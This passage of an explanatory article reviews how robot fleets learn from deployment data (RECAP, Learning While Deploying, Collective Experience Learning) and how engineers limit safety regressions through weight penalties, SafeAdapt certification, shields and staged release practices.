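Suppose the robot grasped shirts by the collar in 30% of the records and by a sleeve in 70%. Of these, 60% of the collar grasps and 20% of the sleeve grasps were positive. Collar grasps make up $0.18/(0.18+0.14)$ of the positive examples, so the new policy grasps the collar 56% of the time.

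An ordinary policy gradient is awkward here because it needs the probability of each movement, which is hard to calculate for π∗0.6 because it produces movements by flow matching, starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps. When Amin and colleagues trained on the same T-shirt data with a version of PPO, the robot folded far fewer shirts an hour.

Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on espresso making and a varied laundry task, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. When it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, its success rate rose to 97% after two rounds of training on 600 attempts each, without any human corrections.

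The box-folding results show why each version needs a test. Each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human help. The success rate rose after both rounds, but the number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second. A factory that checked only the success rate after the first round would have missed that the robot had become slower.

Amin and colleagues say they retrained in batches for convenience, and they consider updating in real time a promising next step.

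### Sixteen robots sharing one policy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, took that step with 16 two-armed robots from the company AGIBOT. Four robots restocked groceries. The other twelve made tea, fruit juice and cocktails or packed shoes, and each of these tasks took three to five minutes. All 16 ran the same policy and sent their records to a central computer, which sent back new weights every 50 training steps. The run lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

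The reward is 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. A critic network learns $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect from a short movement $a$. Ordinary Q-learning would update it using the best possible next movement, but the critic might badly overrate a movement that no robot has tried. A second network therefore predicts the range of ratings for movements that robots actually made in a given state, and training uses one point in that range:

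$$y = r + \gamma^H\, \text{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the movement. A $\tau$ of 0.5 gives the median rating, and 0.9 gives the rating that a tenth of the movements exceed. The program lowers $\tau$ when the ratings are widely spread, because the estimate is then less certain.

Wang and colleagues argue that keeping the whole range preserves rare successes that a single average would obscure. Replacing the range with a single number lowered the average score on the four long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78. But $\tau$ averaged only 0.52 in the first stage of training, before deployment. A success that follows one movement in ten would have little effect on a target that close to the median, so some of the benefit may have another cause.

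The policy update aims for

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed policy that imitates people and $\lambda$ sets how closely the new policy stays to it. Luo and colleagues used a formula of the same form to explain how training spread the wrong-drawer fault, so a critic that overrated a wrong action would cause the same trouble here.

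To move toward this target, the program uses the critic to calculate how a small change to a movement would raise its rating. A technique called adjoint matching converts the result into a small correction for each refining step of the flow model, which avoids the slow and unstable process of sending the signal back through all the steps at once. Unlike RECAP, which can only make recorded movements more or less likely, this update can push the policy toward movements that no robot has made, but it relies more heavily on the critic being right.

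| Training | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human corrections during work | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to many tasks | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with live updates | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 95% average combines success rates with partial-credit scores. The grocery tasks count as success or failure, but each long task gets the average score of its steps, with half a point for a step that needed a retry. On a six-step task, an average of about 0.91 could mean that every attempt finished with one retry, or that half the attempts failed a step completely.

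Live updates raised the overall score from 0.88 to 0.95, but the version without them was not trained on the 60 hours of new data. Retraining the same method once on those 60 hours would show how much the frequent updates matter, but that comparison is missing, as it is for Lyft's system.

### Ninety-six robots learning from their own successes

*Learning While Deploying* still used human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, Collective Experience Learning, that stops using them after an initial stage. People first teach the policy through demonstrations and takeovers. From then on, the policy imitates only successful attempts by the robots, and failures determine which successes it practices most:

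1. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the successes go into a shared store.
2. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
3. It finds the ten stretches of successful attempts that look most similar, allowing for robots that moved up to twice as slowly.
4. It adds a second on either side of each stretch and makes training on those movements more likely.

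If a robot keeps missing a power socket, for example, training concentrates on robots that approached the socket from a similar position and got the plug in. Each recorded movement $i$ has a priority $w_i$, and after each failure the program sets

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + (\text{share of the movement inside a selected stretch})$$

Training picks movements in proportion to their priorities. A new movement starts with a priority of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the movement lies wholly inside a selected stretch and falls to 0.44 if it lies outside. Training is then about three times as likely to pick a movement inside the stretch as one outside it.

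This needs no value network, but three seconds may be too short to include the mistake. In the espresso example, the search would start from the failed insertion instead of the bad grasp, and would help only if some robot had recovered from a similar position.

Each final policy ran 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
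|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

Large fleets produced impressive gains, but with the smallest fleet, performance on every task ended below that of the starting policy. The drops in flower arranging and clothes folding amount to only two or three trials and could be chance. The other drops are larger, including 28 points in phone packaging. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the results can't separate the effect of fleet size from that of the amount of data.

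Further tests on phone packaging with 16 robots show that an update can make a policy worse. The full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When training drew on all the successes equally, the policy fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps worked better than every 1,500 (80.0%) or every 100 (75.0%). *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version. With 120 trials, the margin of error is several points, but the results don't suggest that faster updating is always better.

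The method reduces the need for expert operators but still takes a lot of human work. In the largest run, 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, and people had to label every attempt and reset every scene.

### Continual learners or many frozen versions?

Both fleets fall between batch retraining and continual learning. Each robot follows a frozen policy until new weights arrive, but nobody tests those weights before the robots use them. While the run lasts, people therefore work near robots running an untested policy, which is the main risk of continual learning.

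*Learning While Deploying* also stopped training after four hours, and Collective Experience Learning trained for seven or eight hours on each task. The 120 trials then tested one final version with its weights fixed. These results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that learns for months, because forgetting and loss of plasticity would have more time to appear.

The evidence about lost skills is limited. Wang and colleagues tested one policy on all eight of its tasks, and it did no worse on any of them than with imitation alone, but the training data covered all eight throughout. Collective Experience Learning trained a separate policy for each task and tested it on that task. Amin and colleagues also specialized π∗0.6 for each task, and their results don't show whether the espresso policy can still fold a shirt.

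The three groups measured success and sometimes speed. Some kinds of damage count as failures, such as spilling coffee or poking the table during stool assembly, but moving an arm too close to a person does not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly address safety.

A large fleet makes testing faster. One robot would need days to run 3,000 trials, but 96 robots making a combined 24 attempts a minute would need about two hours. Engineers could pause training each evening, run the trials overnight and release the new version in the morning. But these policies are still far from a failure rate of 0.1%. The phone-packaging policy failed in 2 of 120 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

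### Penalties on important weights

Another approach is to let the agent keep learning but limit how far its weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and then adds a penalty to training on the new one:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. It applies to the weights directly, whereas the penalty that kept Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm from forgetting applied to the policy's outputs.

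The penalty discourages a weight from changing but doesn't limit how far it can move, so it can't guarantee that the robot stays safe. Suppose a single weight has an old value of 0, the robot becomes unsafe if the weight passes 1, and $\lambda F$ is 4. If the new task's reward rises by $g$ for each unit the weight moves, training settles where the slopes of the reward and the penalty are equal, at $g/4$. A reward slope of 2 moves the weight to 0.5, which is safe, but a slope of 8 moves it to 2, which is unsafe.

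Importance is also averaged over the old task's data. A weight that matters only in rare cases, such as when a child runs in front of the robot, may therefore get a low importance score, and the method will do little to keep it from changing.

### Certifying a safe region with SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces soft penalties on parameter changes with hard limits. Its three-step method adapts a policy that is safe on an old task to a new one, with a proof that the policy stays safe on the old task.

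The engineers first supply a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to a dangerous state on the next step. In Frozen Lake, a game where an agent must cross a small grid without falling through holes in the ice, moving toward an adjacent hole is unsafe. The program uses the rule to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state.

The program then looks for a range around each weight, from $\theta_i - \alpha_i$ to $\theta_i + \alpha_i$, within which every combination of weights keeps the agent safe. It can't test every combination, so it calculates with the ranges themselves. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Carrying such bounds through the whole network gives a worst case for each action's probability.

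The certificate requires the safe actions in each listed state to have a total probability above $M/(1+M)$, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75%, so the safe actions average more than 25% each and the unsafe action has less than 25%. An agent that always takes its most likely action will therefore take a safe one. The program makes the ranges as wide as it can while this condition holds.

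Finally, the agent learns the new task with PPO, and after every update the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ \theta_i^{\text{old}} - \alpha_i),\ \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha_i\big)$$

The proof covers the whole region, so it holds after every update and nobody has to retest the agent for the listed hazards. Anisimov and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on a 4 × 4 lake, moved the holes, and let the agents adapt. All of them learned to cross the new lake. The table shows how they then performed on the old one.

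| Method | Listed states with a safe choice | Agents that avoided the holes | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 88% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The ten agents chose safely in 94% of the dangerous states, but four of them still fell in. On lakes of up to 8 × 8 squares, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old map and did slightly worse on the new map at the largest size.

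The guarantee covers only safety, so an updated agent can still get worse at its old task. In a second game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again made a safe choice in every listed state, compared with 93% for the other two methods, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Unrestricted PPO's reward on that task fell just as much.

The method is a long way from working on a household robot. It needs a finite list of states, but a camera can produce too many images to list. The calculated bounds also get looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the certified region and leaves less room to learn. The proof assumes that every dangerous state has a safe action and that danger is always one step away. But a fast-moving arm may become unable to avoid a collision several steps before it happens.

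The certificate also covers only the old task's hazards. It doesn't protect the agent from new holes in the ice. If a gripper wears down until a once-safe grip drops parts, the list is also wrong. SafeAdapt therefore works best for hazards that stay the same and that engineers can define exactly.

### Shields that block actions

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out, without changing the policy. If the action would break a rule, the shield replaces it with a safe one. A delivery robot's shield might slow the robot to walking pace whenever a sensor detects a person within two meters.

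A shield works with any policy, including one that learns constantly, because the shield stays fixed while the weights change. It also doesn't require a proof about every setting of the weights, as SafeAdapt does. Anisimov and colleagues object that shields usually require a model of the environment, depend on a mechanism that must keep working, and can hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely.

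A fairly simple answer to the last objection is to count how often the shield blocks an action. If it blocked one action in 10,000 last month and one in 500 this month, the policy has probably become less safe or its surroundings more dangerous, even though nobody has been hurt. The training records also need to show which actions the shield replaced. Otherwise the robot could learn false lessons from them, as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot could from being carried indoors.

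For physical robots, a shield seems more practical today than a certified region. A speed limit near people is easy to state and test, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. But a shield can enforce only rules that engineers can write down and sensors can check. For example, it would stop a robot from hitting a person but not from opening the wrong drawer.

### Releasing a new version

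Four operating measures can limit the damage from a bad update, whichever method produced it. None of the studies here compared robots with and without these measures, so the evidence for them is indirect.

**Trial on a few machines.** In the earlier example, an update that raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% caused about 500 failures on its first day in a fleet of 1,000 robots. If only ten robots had received the update, there would have been about five. A rule to stop after three failures would catch the bad update within a day about 88% of the time and stop a harmless one about 1.4% of the time.

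The fleet results support such trials, since several updates made policies worse. They also show that testing on one machine isn't enough. During the teaching stage for phone charging, the same policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on one test robot and 28 of 60 on another of the same model. The trial group should include old and new machines in different places.

**A fixed set of regression tests** contains tasks that every new version must pass, including ones the robot rarely meets, such as walking on ice. The clearest reason for these tests is catastrophic forgetting. Engineers should record how a robot fails as well as how often, or they will miss faults such as using the wrong drawer. They also need some fresh tests each time, because repeated changes can overfit the robot to the fixed set.

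**Drift limits.** A company can measure how far a new policy's actions differ from the tested version's and retest when the difference passes a limit. The evidence that this works is weak. Harmless policy churn could constantly trigger a strict limit. A loose limit on average drift could miss the loss of a whole skill, like the loss seen in Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm. Measuring drift separately in dangerous situations should work better, but this needs testing.

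**Returning to a stored version** needs the least evidence, because a reinstalled frozen policy behaves as it did before, provided the engineers restore everything it depends on as well as its weights. They also need to know which version each robot was using when a fault occurred. The 96-robot fleet's system makes this possible by attaching the policy's version to every set of actions it sends. If the grippers have worn since the stored version was last tested, it needs a new test.

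A company could write all four measures into a pre-approved change plan like those US medical regulators accept. For a robot near people, the best-supported combination at present is to retrain in batches, test each version, try it on a few machines, and add a simple shield that doesn't learn. Fleet learning could supply the data for each new version, as long as the robots that learn between tests work where a failure can't hurt anyone.
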